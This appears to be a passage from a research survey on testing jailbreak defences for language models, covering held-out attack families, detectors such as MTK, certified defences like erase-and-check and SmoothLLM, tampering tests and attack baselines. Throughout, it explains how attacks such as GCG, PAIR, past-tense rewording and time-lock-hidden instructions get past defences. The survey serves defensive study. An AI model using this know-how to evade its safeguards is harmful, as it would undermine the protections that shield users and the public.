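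5. Put the family back, set the next one aside and build the defence again from scratch, until every family has had its turn.

The tester ends up with one attack success rate per family. The highest of these deserves as much attention as the average, because an attacker needs only one family that works. It is also worth building a version with all the families. If D is that version and D₋ᵢ is the one built without family i, then

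gap for family i = ASR of i against D₋ᵢ − ASR of i against D.

The gap measures how much the defence's success against an attack family depends on that family having been used in its design, so a gap near zero means that the defence resists those attacks about as well without it.

The test fails if information about the missing family leaks into the defence. Two families with different names may share a template, such as the opening lines of a role-play, and a defence that learned those lines from one will catch the other. The training and test attacks may also use the same harmful requests, so that the defence detects the request rather than the method of disguising it. Developers may also try several settings and keep whichever does best on the test attacks. Each such choice fits the defence a little more closely to attacks that were meant to be kept out of its design.

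### AttentionSwitch: learning from plain requests

The highest recent figure for this kind of generalisation comes from *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, November 2026), a defence that needs very few examples. A language model contains many attention heads, components that each gather information from other parts of the text. AttentionSwitch selects a fifth of them, multiplies each one's output by a factor between one fifth and five that depends on the prompt, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

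Obidov and colleagues trained the defence on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers. They then sent nine types of harmful prompt to five open models. When the 15 harmful examples were all plain requests without jailbreaks, the defended models rejected 96.44% of the test prompts. Including hand-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks in the examples barely changed the rate, which rose to 96.58%.

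The 96.44% average rejection rate includes plain requests, the only type this version was trained on. Without them, the average is 96.1%. The undefended models already rejected 71% of all the test prompts, so the defence cut the share that got through from about 29% to about 4%, still a large improvement.

The eight jailbreak types in the test come from only three families. Six are gradient searches, and the other two are hand-written prompts and PAIR, which uses another model to search for prompts. Obidov and colleagues chose the defence's settings using hand-written examples and examples from GCG, a gradient search, so PAIR is the only family kept out of the design completely. The models rejected 94% of PAIR prompts on average, and the weakest model rejected 85%.

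Obidov and colleagues then ran GCG and PAIR afresh against the defended models, again using the version trained on plain requests. The average rejection rate for these two attacks fell from 94.7% with the fixed prompts to 85.2%, so nearly three times as many attacks got through. The largest drop was for GCG on a DeepSeek model, from 92.8% to 71.5%. The rate for PAIR on a Llama 3.1 model fell almost as far, from 98.3% to 78.3%. With no defence, that Llama model rejected 71.5% of PAIR prompts, so most of the defence's apparent benefit had gone.

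The attacks that *AttentionSwitch* calls adaptive are closer to a generic search. They respond to the defended model's behaviour, and GCG can compute gradients through the defence, but nobody redesigned either attack to exploit how the defence rescales attention heads.

Training on plain requests may work because the defence amplifies the model's existing reaction to harmful content, and most jailbreaks leave some of that reaction in place. If so, the defence should do worse when the harmful content is hard to recognise, as in a cipher or a request spread over a long conversation. None of the nine types tests either case separately.

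### MTK: a detector built without jailbreaks

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents MTK, a detector trained without any jailbreaks. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts by how close their internal representations are to that of the new prompt, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout the layers, while jailbreaks tend to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others. The detector learns the usual sequence of ranks from harmless prompts and flags unusual ones.

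Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten attacks and four open models. Its average AUROC was 0.94, which means the detector would score a randomly chosen jailbreak as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 94% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The ten attacks are more varied than those in the AttentionSwitch test, and include translating a request into Zulu and splitting it into parts that look innocent.

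How useful MTK is depends on how many false alarms a service can accept. It caught 93% of GCG attacks with a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts, but 19% with one that flags 0.1%. Anthropic's newer guard flagged 0.05% of live exchanges, so a large service would probably want a false-alarm rate near 0.1%.

One possible leak is that some test jailbreaks are disguised versions of requests in the reference set. The harmful requests behind the test jailbreaks came from AdvBench, a public collection, and so did 100 of the 800 harmful reference prompts, although the paper states that the two sets come from different datasets. Any overlap probably made little difference. In a separate experiment on Llama 2, reference sets with harmful prompts only from AdvBench scored an average of 0.885, and those with harmful prompts from a different collection scored 0.884.

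The choice of settings is a bigger concern. On three of the attacks, the chosen method of spotting unusual sequences scored 0.94, while two alternatives scored 0.88 and 0.81. Zhang and colleagues also tried several distance measures and made the best-performing one the default. If they chose these settings by their scores on the test attacks, they tuned the detector on those attacks, even though they never trained it on them.

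Zhang and colleagues adapted one of the attacks, GCG, to their own defence, MTK. They added a term that pulls the prompt's internal representation towards the harmless references and away from the harmful ones. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded 72% of the time and MTK detected 76% of the prompts. From these figures they calculate that 17% of attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. On another model, this combined rate was 13%. For four older detectors, each facing an attack adapted to it, the rate ranged from 48% to 92%.

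That comparison favours MTK. The attacks on the older detectors could work directly on the signals those detectors use. A ranking has no usable derivative, so the attack on MTK had to optimise a substitute, which might not change the ranks as intended. Athalye and colleagues found in 2018 that image defences with a step of this kind often looked strong only because the attacks had no usable derivative to follow. One result here suggests the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on evading the detector from 0.1 to 0.3 in one version of the attack, the detection rate rose from 75% to 100%, so the attack was probably optimising the wrong quantity. A search that needs only the detector's verdicts, or an attack on a smooth approximation of the ranking, would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts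 in every layer.

They also report good results on pictures, but they first rebuilt the reference set to include pictures. Their experiment therefore does not show how a detector built for text would handle pictures without that preparation.

### FrameShield: new topics, familiar attacks

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, February 2026) describes FrameShield, a detector that tries to separate what a prompt asks for from how it presents the request. For instance, a prompt can bring up a bribe in a direct question or in a letter to a trusted adviser. The detector learns from about 1,200 harmless prompts how they present their requests, and flags any prompt whose presentation differs too much from theirs.

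Farzam and colleagues argue that a detector that looks only at how a request is presented, and ignores the request itself, should also work on new requests. They tested this by holding back topics such as fraud or cybersecurity. The harmful prompts on both the familiar and the new topics were PAIR jailbreaks and variations on them written by GPT-4.1. The part of the system that separates a request from its presentation had also been trained on prompts of this kind, so the test doesn't cover new families of attack.

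In the version that chooses which layer of the model to read, accuracy averaged over eight models was 81% on familiar topics and 74% on new ones. Accuracy was higher on new topics for three of the models and lower for the other five, falling from 94% to 65% in the worst case. Farzam and colleagues report no adaptive attack.

| Defence | Kept out of training | How new the attacks were | Adaptation of the held-out attacks |
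|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionSwitch (version trained on plain requests) | All jailbreaks | New families | GCG and PAIR run afresh against the defence, but not redesigned |
| MTK | All jailbreaks | New families | GCG only, redesigned by the defence's own authors |
| FrameShield | Some request topics | New prompts from a known family | None |

### Two results that point the other way

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker generalisation. Kirch and colleagues collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes did well on the methods they were trained on but often badly on methods left out of training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms.

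Their result is compatible with those for AttentionSwitch and MTK because the task is different. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones, while MTK only has to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Across the three results, the defences that still worked on unseen attacks had not learned from any jailbreaks. A defence that learns the features of particular attacks may be more likely to fail when those features change.

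*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) tested several defences, including Circuit Breakers, against experienced people hired to attack them over many-turn conversations. Reported success rates against these defences were below 10% for automated attacks that used a single message, but the human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of requests.

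Some of that difference comes from the longer conversations, but the attackers were also people instead of programs, and they could change course after each reply. The study does not show how much each change contributed. This hardly matters to a developer, since a real attacker can make all of these changes at once. Developers have worked on many-turn attacks since 2024, so the 70% is weak evidence about current systems. The study still shows that a defence can pass many tests of one kind and fail when it is first tested in another way.

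### From held-out families to future attacks

Researchers who report success on held-out attack families usually want to draw a conclusion about attacks that do not exist yet. Held-out families are informative about future ones if both are random draws from the same pool, just as a pollster can learn about a whole population from a few people if they were chosen at random.

Suppose for a moment that they are. The size of the sample is then the number of families, because a thousand prompts from one family mostly repeat the same information. If a defence withstands all of k independent families, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the share of families in the pool that would defeat it is at most

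1 − 0.05^(1/k).

Even on the most favourable assumption, a defence that has no failures on ten new families could still fail on up to 26% of families, at 95% confidence. With three new families, as in the AttentionSwitch test, that limit rises to 63%, even though the test used 2,115 prompts. Getting it below 5% would take 59 families without a single failure, and nobody has that many distinct kinds of jailbreak to test with.

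The assumption is also false because attackers choose which attacks to use. If a defence fails against 5% of attack families, an attacker who tries one family at random has a 5% chance of success. An attacker who tries 20 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, and with 50 the chance is 92%. Attackers can also study the defence and design a new attack against it, as Nasr and colleagues did with 12 published defences.

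Passing these tests is a reasonable argument for preferring a defence to one that has only been shown to stop the attacks in its training data. New attacks often build on known methods, which the coding agents in *Claudini*, for example, mostly recombined. A defence that copes with many known families should therefore be better prepared for the next one. Passing is still not a good reason to trust the defence, since recombining known components was enough to defeat SAGE.

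*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing image defences, describes resistance to attacks that do not adapt as "necessary but not sufficient". The same is true of passing a held-out test with fixed prompts. Failing is strong evidence against a defence, because one that cannot stop a published attack left out of its training will not do better against somebody who is trying to beat it. Passing shows that a low attack success rate is not explained by the defence having memorised its training attacks. As with other fixed tests, the result is also a fair guide to protection against people who copy published jailbreaks.

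A tester can learn more by combining this method with adaptation. The tester builds the defence without one family of attacks, then gives that family's method to an attacker who knows the defence and has time to work on it. This estimates how the defence performs against someone who brings an unfamiliar technique and persists. The 85% rejection rate for AttentionSwitch is the closest result here to such an estimate, but it is probably too high because Obidov and colleagues ran the two attacks without redesigning them.

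## Evidence about a defence that does not depend on a particular attack

Every test described so far runs some attack and counts how often it works, so the result depends on which attacks the tester had. Developers can get evidence that depends less on the choice of attacks in three ways. They can prove that no attack in a defined set will work. They can give a tester more power over the model than a real attacker would have and see whether the defence still holds. Or they can measure how often a known attack succeeds by chance and calculate how likely it is to succeed given many more attempts.

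### Erase-and-check

A certificate is a proof that no attack in a defined set can defeat a defence. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example for language models. Its method, erase-and-check, defends against strings an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request, such as the suffixes GCG produces. The method needs a filter that labels text harmful or safe, and a maximum suffix length, d.

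1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

With d = 20 this takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion. Suppose the filter recognises a plain harmful request, and an attacker adds a suffix of 13 tokens to it. After 13 deletions only the plain request remains, and the filter flags it. The same happens with a suffix of any length up to 20, whatever tokens it contains. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and the 21 checks cover them all.

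If P is the plain request and α is any suffix of at most d tokens, then

chance that erase-and-check flags P + α ≥ chance that the filter flags P.

A tester can therefore calculate the certified detection rate without running any attacks, by measuring how often the filter recognises plain harmful requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of 520 requests. With a small classifier trained for the task, they certified detection of all 120 requests in their test set. The certificate matters for this classifier because GCG suffixes of 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero when it was used alone. The method gives no guarantee for harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form, such as the 8% that Llama 2 missed.

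Checking 21 versions also gives the filter 21 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99^21 ≈ 19%.

The checks are not independent, because each version differs from the next by a single token, and a filter that passes one usually passes the next. Kumar and colleagues found that about 97% of harmless prompts got through with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the classifier, which they had also trained on shortened harmless prompts. This training matters because deleting words can make a harmless question look alarming. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill a" without its last two words. Even a 2% false refusal rate would be high for a large service. Even with a filter that flags as little as Anthropic's newer guard, at 0.05%, 21 independent checks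 would flag about 1% of prompts.

The method needs more computation as the certified set grows. To cover a block of up to 20 tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt, the filter has to check every possible block, which takes 811 checks for a 50-token prompt. To cover tokens scattered through the prompt, it has to check every combination of deletions, which takes about 60,000 checks for a 20-token prompt with up to six scattered tokens. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six, even with the small classifier.

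### SmoothLLM and its successors

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that changing a few characters in a GCG suffix usually stops it working. The defence makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a percentage q of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge classifies each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an answer from the majority group.

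In 2023 tests, this defence cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on the open model Vicuna and about half on Llama 2. The model has to answer N damaged copies of every prompt, and it understands damaged text less well. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The certificate comes from the majority vote. Let a be the chance that a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer. If the copies are independent and ties count in favour of the defence, then

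chance that the defence works = sum over t from N/2 to N of C(N, t) × a^t × (1 − a)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and a = 70%, the defence works 95% of the time. With a = 40%, it works 37% of the time, and using 100 copies lowers that to 3%. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is already more common, so it helps only if a single altered copy is usually safe.

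To calculate a without running the attack, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Then a is the chance that at least k of the random changes land in the suffix. For example, if 24 characters are changed in a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, an average of ten changes fall in the suffix, and the chance of at least six is about 98%. So if k is 6, a is about 98% and the defence almost never fails.

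Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked that assumption on two small models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more characters, the attack's success rate fell gradually and then levelled off above zero, at 1.3% in one fitted curve and 4.3% in another. They propose a weaker assumption, that once k characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. In their worked example, k is 6 and ε is 5%. A single copy then has at least a 93% chance of being safe, and the formula gives ten copies a failure rate below one in 10,000.

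That last step is doubtful, because the 5% is an average over many suffixes. The average would also be 5% if one suffix in 20 survived every change and the other 19 always failed. Voting would not stop the surviving suffix, which would succeed in all ten copies, so the defence would fail on 5% of suffixes. An attacker would use only those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also fit their curves to known attacks and assume an attacker who does not adapt, so their certificate still depends on particular attacks.

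In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a repair step. After altering each copy, the system corrects, translates or paraphrases it so that the model receives ordinary text. Their theorem puts no limit on the type of attack. The defence works with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

a ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N).

For a 95% guarantee with ten copies, the bound requires a single altered copy to be safe 89% of the time. The exact formula above shows that 70% is enough, so the bound is loose, though the paper calls it tight. The probability that an altered copy is safe, *a*, depends on the attack, and nobody knows its value for an attack that does not exist yet. Lin and colleagues try to derive it by assuming that refusals rise in proportion to the amount of alteration, at a rate they call a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant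 is a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum. If a jailbreak still works when paraphrased, refusals may not rise at all.

A certificate can also be wrong. The defence in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the model many times, hiding a random part of the prompt each time, and takes a majority vote. In the recommended setting, the model sees 70% of the tokens in each run. A single token changed by an attacker therefore appears in 70% of the votes, and in the worst case the attacker controls all of those votes, enough to decide the result. Without further assumptions, no guarantee is possible for even one changed token, yet the paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens. Its theorem and its proof state different conditions, and the reported radius is larger than either allows.

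### Requests in other words

Instead of adding a suffix, attackers can turn a request for a scam email into a scene in a play, or build up to it over several messages. Deleting tokens from the end of the scene does not recover the plain request, so erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch the scene only if its filter already recognises the scene as harmful. SmoothLLM's certificate doesn't apply either, because the scene means much the same after a few typing errors.

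In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this with 100 fluent jailbreaks on six open models. The average success rate was 13.33% with no defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM and 13.16% with erase-and-check, however much text it erased. Several problems weaken this evidence. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, so the 13.33% comes entirely from the other two. With erase-and-check, the success rate on one DeepSeek model rose from 0% to 11%, although a filter that can only block prompts should not be able to raise it. Pratap and colleagues also count 91 successful jailbreaks among cases where every shortened version was unsafe, but erase-and-check as originally described would have rejected all of those prompts. Their version of the method or their labels must differ from the original. The experiment isn't needed to show that fluent rewording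 falls outside both certificates, since that follows from their definitions.

A defence may still help against attacks outside its certified set. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses fluent prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. Like other test results, this does not establish how well the defence would work against a new attack.

Another approach is to prove something about the system around the model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes an assistant in which ordinary code labels each input by its source, such as the operator, the user or a web page. A fixed program then uses only the trusted inputs to decide which operation to run and which actions to allow. When inputs are combined, the result gets the lowest trust level among them, so text from a web page can never authorise an email, however it is worded.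 Shkolnikov could prove this by checking every case because there are only finitely many combinations of trust levels.

The proof covers the assistant's actions but not the text of its answers. For the text, Shkolnikov measured how often the assistant resisted planted instructions. The defences raised this rate from 27% to 94% on held-out tests, and it was 87% when the attacks adapted. A proof about actions suits prompt injection, where the harm often lies in an action, but the harm in a jailbreak usually lies in the answer itself, which no rule about permissions can certify as safe.

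| Guarantee | What it covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Every suffix of up to d tokens | The filter recognises the plain request |
| SmoothLLM | Suffixes that stop working after k changes | The attack always fails after k changes |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Suffixes that nearly always stop working after k changes | The exceptions are as rare for a new attack as for the known ones |
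| Lin and colleagues | Any attack | The model refuses a single altered copy well over half the time |
| Shkolnikov | Actions, but not the text of answers | The source labels are correct and nobody has tampered with the program that checks them |

### Why a general certificate is hard to get

Researchers have certificates for image classifiers, but *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why these are difficult to reproduce for language models. An attack on an image classifier has a precise goal, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and testers usually rely on a fallible judge to decide whether an output is harmful.

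A developer could run a particular judge on every answer and block whatever it flags as harmful. This would guarantee that no answer flagged by that judge reaches the user. Rando and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of a defence that scores perfectly by construction. The guarantee would be true but almost useless, because it would cover only the answers that the judge flags, and an attacker could look for harmful answers that it misses.

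The set of possible jailbreak attacks has no natural limit. With images, researchers could restrict the attacker to tiny changes, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog should change the label. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so any text of any length counts as a possible attack. A certificate has to cover a defined set of prompts, and any set small enough to prove something about leaves out prompts that people can easily write.

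Rando and colleagues also report an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than adversarial images. On this view, a language model only needs to avoid certain outputs in all contexts, while a classifier has to get every label right in its proper context. The language model's goal is simpler to state, but a developer still has to specify which outputs are forbidden. Rando and colleagues themselves advise working on narrow, precisely defined problems, as image researchers did with small pixel changes. Certified resistance to suffixes is one such problem. They add that the pixel problem remains unsolved after a decade.

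*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no fast filter can pick out the harmful prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that can be locked quickly but opened only by a long calculation. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not speed it up.

A program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes many random choices between words. An attacker can replace the random numbers behind those choices with a harmful instruction locked in a puzzle that takes time to solve. The word choices then encode the puzzle, but the text still looks like any other innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the puzzle from the word choices, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in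 time, and without solving it, the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must be much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights while in service. The innocent prompts must vary enough to hide a message in. Most importantly, the model is purpose-built, which Ball and colleagues acknowledge is contrived. They also prove versions in which even a slower, more powerful filter fails, but there the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker uses.

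Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for filters that check the model's answers. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to determine, such as a long business plan with damaging consequences that are hard to foresee. A filter for such answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. The theorem does not apply when the harm is easy to recognise, as in plain instructions for a weapon, and they say that a filter for those answers is trivial to construct.

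These results rule out a fast filter that is guaranteed to work in front of every possible model. They leave open a filter as capable as the model, a defence that reads the model's internal state, and a fast filter that works well for one particular model. Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their theorems do not establish this for the models people use, because nobody has shown that those models solve puzzles hidden in their prompts.

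Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in practice. As they allowed filters more calls to a model, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful answers by keywords, which is unreliable, so some of the remaining "harmful" answers may be scoring errors. A rate above zero is also unsurprising, since safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely rather than impossible. A developer needs to know how far above zero the rate is and how much an attacker can raise it.

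### Giving the tester more access than an attacker

If a developer can't prove that a defence works, they can look for a test that is harder to withstand than any real attack. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes layers of numbers called activations, which determine its answer. An ordinary attacker can influence these only through the words of the prompt, but a tester with the model's weights can change them directly. The tester can also briefly retrain the model to comply with harmful requests and measure how quickly it stops refusing.

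In principle, such a test can limit what any prompt could achieve. Let h(x) be the activations that prompt x produces at some layer, and let s(h) be the chance of a harmful answer when the activations are h. Suppose the tester can set the activations to anything in a set S. If S includes the activations of every possible prompt, then

highest s(h(x)) over all prompts x ≤ highest s(h) over everything in S.

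If S is large enough, a defence that withstands every change in S would withstand every prompt, including those from attack families nobody has invented. The bound applies only if the tester also finds the worst point in S, or comes close. Searching over activations is easier than searching over text, because activations, like pixels, can change by tiny amounts. A failed search of S is therefore better evidence of a strong defence than a failed search for a suffix, though it is not proof.

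The size of S is harder to choose. Testers usually start from the activations of a plain harmful request and allow changes up to a set distance. They can measure how far known jailbreaks move the activations and set the distance to at least that much. But an unfamiliar jailbreak could move them further, and then the inequality would no longer hold.

In 2025 Che and colleagues compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that tamper with a model's weights or activations. They found that the success rate of tampering gave a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks left out of the comparison would do. This supports using tampering tests to set an approximate upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. But the pattern was found among known attacks, so it has the same weakness as a test on held-out families.

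Developers can also tamper with a model's activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Casper and colleagues proposed this method, latent adversarial training, in 2024 for failures that developers cannot foresee. The hope is that many different prompts cause similar disturbances inside the model, so that one kind of training protects against them all. Rando and colleagues count this among the ad hoc defences whose security nobody can yet analyse formally.

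A test is uninformative if the tester has too much power. With no limit on how far activations can be moved, a tester can replace the activations of a refusal with those of a helpful answer, and then almost any model that is able to give the answer will give it. The attack success rate is 100% for good and bad defences alike. Retraining has the same problem, because an attacker who can edit the weights can in principle undo any refusal. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody would test an image classifier this way, since the attacker could retrain it to be inaccurate.

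Whether the test is too harsh depends on how people will access the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so tampering is a realistic attack. If the model stays on the developer's servers, a defence that fails after retraining may still stop every jailbreak prompt users send. In that case, the test mainly shows whether the model has lost a dangerous ability or has only learned to refuse. A model that never had dangerous knowledge cannot reveal it under any attack, though a determined attacker might teach the model that knowledge.

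For a closed model, then, passing a tampering test is informative, but failing it may not be. In a held-out test with fixed prompts, by contrast, a failure is the more informative result. A pass on a tampering test still needs checking, because a badly tuned attack can make a weak defence look strong, as happened with the image defences that hid their gradients. Rando and colleagues note that an attack on the weights may have to search a space with a thousand times as many dimensions as an attack on the input, and involves choosing many more settings.

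Tampering with the model also provides little evidence about a separate guard that reads the prompts and answers. For a similarly demanding test of the guard, a tester can place it in front of a model with no safety training, so that the model's own refusals don't make the guard look more effective than it is.

### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Tests are usually much smaller than the use that follows. A developer might try an attack 1,000 times before release, and attackers might try it a million times afterwards. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

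1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A defence that blocks every attempt in a test may still be broken by later ones. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 0.3% per attempt. If the chance were 0.3%, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation treats every attempt as equally promising, but some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. The average can then be a poor guide to how many requests will eventually yield. In each of these examples the average chance of success is 0.1% per attempt:

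| How the chance varies between requests | Share of requests broken after 1,000 attempts at each |
|---|---|
| 0.1% for every request | 63% |
| Close to zero for most, much higher for a few | 21% |
| 10% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% |

The middle row assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 99.9. SABER, a method published in 2026, fits a Beta distribution to the results of a modest number of attempts at each request and uses it to predict the success rate for a larger number. Such predictions are useful for comparing attacks because the attack that looks strongest can change with the number of attempts.

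Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviours by looking at the most dangerous requests instead of the average. For each request in a sample, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They measured how the highest probability rose as the sample grew, then extended the trend to the much larger number of requests a deployed model would receive. A developer can use this forecast to anticipate a behaviour that never appeared in an ordinary test, where each request gets a single answer.

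Real attempts depend on one another in other ways too. An attacker who reads the replies can improve the next prompt, which raises the chance of success over time. A company may suspend the account after 50 suspicious messages, which ends the sequence early. A guard that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block every exact copy of a prompt it has already blocked. The simple formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success in the first case and overestimates it in the other two.

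When the measured success rate is as low as 0.1%, every apparent success could be a false positive from the judge, so a tester has to read them all before extrapolating from the rate.

All these methods assume that future attempts will come from the same source as the ones in the sample. They are useful for predicting what a known attack will achieve with a larger budget, but they cannot predict a new family of attacks. Suppose a defence lets through 0.1% of role-play prompts, and somebody then invents an unrelated attack that works 20% of the time. Testing a million more role-play prompts would have made the 0.1% figure more precise, but it would not have revealed the weakness to the new attack.

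## Why a new attack has no ready-made defence to be measured against

Every existing defence predates a new jailbreak, so the researchers who invent it have to choose a defence baseline, which is the defended system they measure the attack against. The same attack can look strong or weak depending on that choice.

They can choose from five kinds of baseline:

| Baseline | What a high success rate against it shows | Main weakness |
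|---|---|---|
| The undefended model | The model's own safety training does not cover the attack | A simple filter might stop the attack |
| A defence made for other attacks | The attack lacks the feature that this defence detects or disrupts | The attack may never have been likely to have that feature |
| A defence built by the attack's author | One attempt to stop the attack failed | The author gains if the attempt fails |
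| A defence generated from a few examples | A standard procedure could not learn to stop the attack from those examples | The procedure may suit some kinds of attack badly |
| A strong general system | The attack works where other known attacks fail | Most such systems are closed to researchers |

### The undefended model

The simplest baseline is a model with no defence beyond its own safety training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that rewording a harmful request as a question about the past was often enough to get an answer. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% for plain requests to 88% with 20 rewordings of each. They presented this as a gap in safety training, which a test on a model with no added defence can establish.

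Comparing two attacks on an undefended model tends to favour the newer one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their past-tense attack with GCG suffixes that other researchers had computed on the open model Vicuna. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, both attacks succeeded on 47% of requests, as scored by the same judge. On the newer GPT-4o, the past-tense attack succeeded on 65% and the suffixes on 1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers patch the attacks they know about. The drop may also have another cause. Huang, Li and Tang (2024) note in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that such suffixes transfer well mainly when the open model learned from the closed one, and Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT conversations. If patching explains most of the drop, the new attack leads partly because nobody has responded to it yet.

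### The perplexity filter, paraphrase and retokenisation

Many attack papers add a few standard defences from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Jain and colleagues adapted four methods from research on images and tested them against GCG:

- The perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as too improbable. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so they score very high.
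- Paraphrasing has a second model rewrite the prompt, which usually loses the suffix.
- Retokenisation splits the text into smaller tokens than usual, to break up the combinations on which the attack depends.
- A cheap form of adversarial training mixes harmful prompts written by people, each paired with a refusal, into the model's training.

The first three had these effects on Vicuna, which answered about 5% of the harmful requests with no attack at all:

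| Defence | GCG success rate | Cost on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | Blocks 11% of ordinary instructions |
| Paraphrase | 5% | Quality of answers falls by about 10% |
| Retokenisation | 52% | Share of answers preferred to a reference model's falls from 54% to 48% |

When Jain and colleagues tried the adversarial training on other models, it made almost no difference, and GCG still succeeded on 95 to 96% of requests.

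They also tried to get round their own defences. When they changed GCG to favour probable text, nearly all its prompts passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed a version that checks ten tokens at a time. They concluded that the available search methods were weak and might improve. They called their four defences "simply intended to be baselines", meaning a record of what the field could do by borrowing existing ideas.

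Researchers have used these methods for years. *ArtPrompt* (2024), which hides words in pictures made of text characters, followed Jain and colleagues in using a perplexity filter and paraphrasing, and also tried retokenisation. *MemPoison* (May 2026), an attack that plants false entries in an AI agent's memory, considered a perplexity filter and paraphrasing as possible defences. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (August 2026) included the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM.

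Using the same defences in every paper makes results easier to compare, but a perplexity filter is a weak test of an attack that writes ordinary sentences. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* sets the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among the plain harmful requests. Any prompt at or below that threshold passes, so passing shows little more than that the attack is fluent. Perplexity filters also do poorly against many less fluent disguises. In tests for *DecipherGuard* (2025), a defence against disguised requests, a perplexity filter stopped only 29% of jailbreaks across ten kinds, including ciphers and translation into Zulu.

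An author who can choose among published defences can usually find one that the attack will beat. Luo and Han cite a comparison of 19 attacks and nine defences in which no defence was best against every attack. If an attack paper reports beating three defences, those three may therefore have been unsuited to the attack, whether or not the author chose them for that reason.

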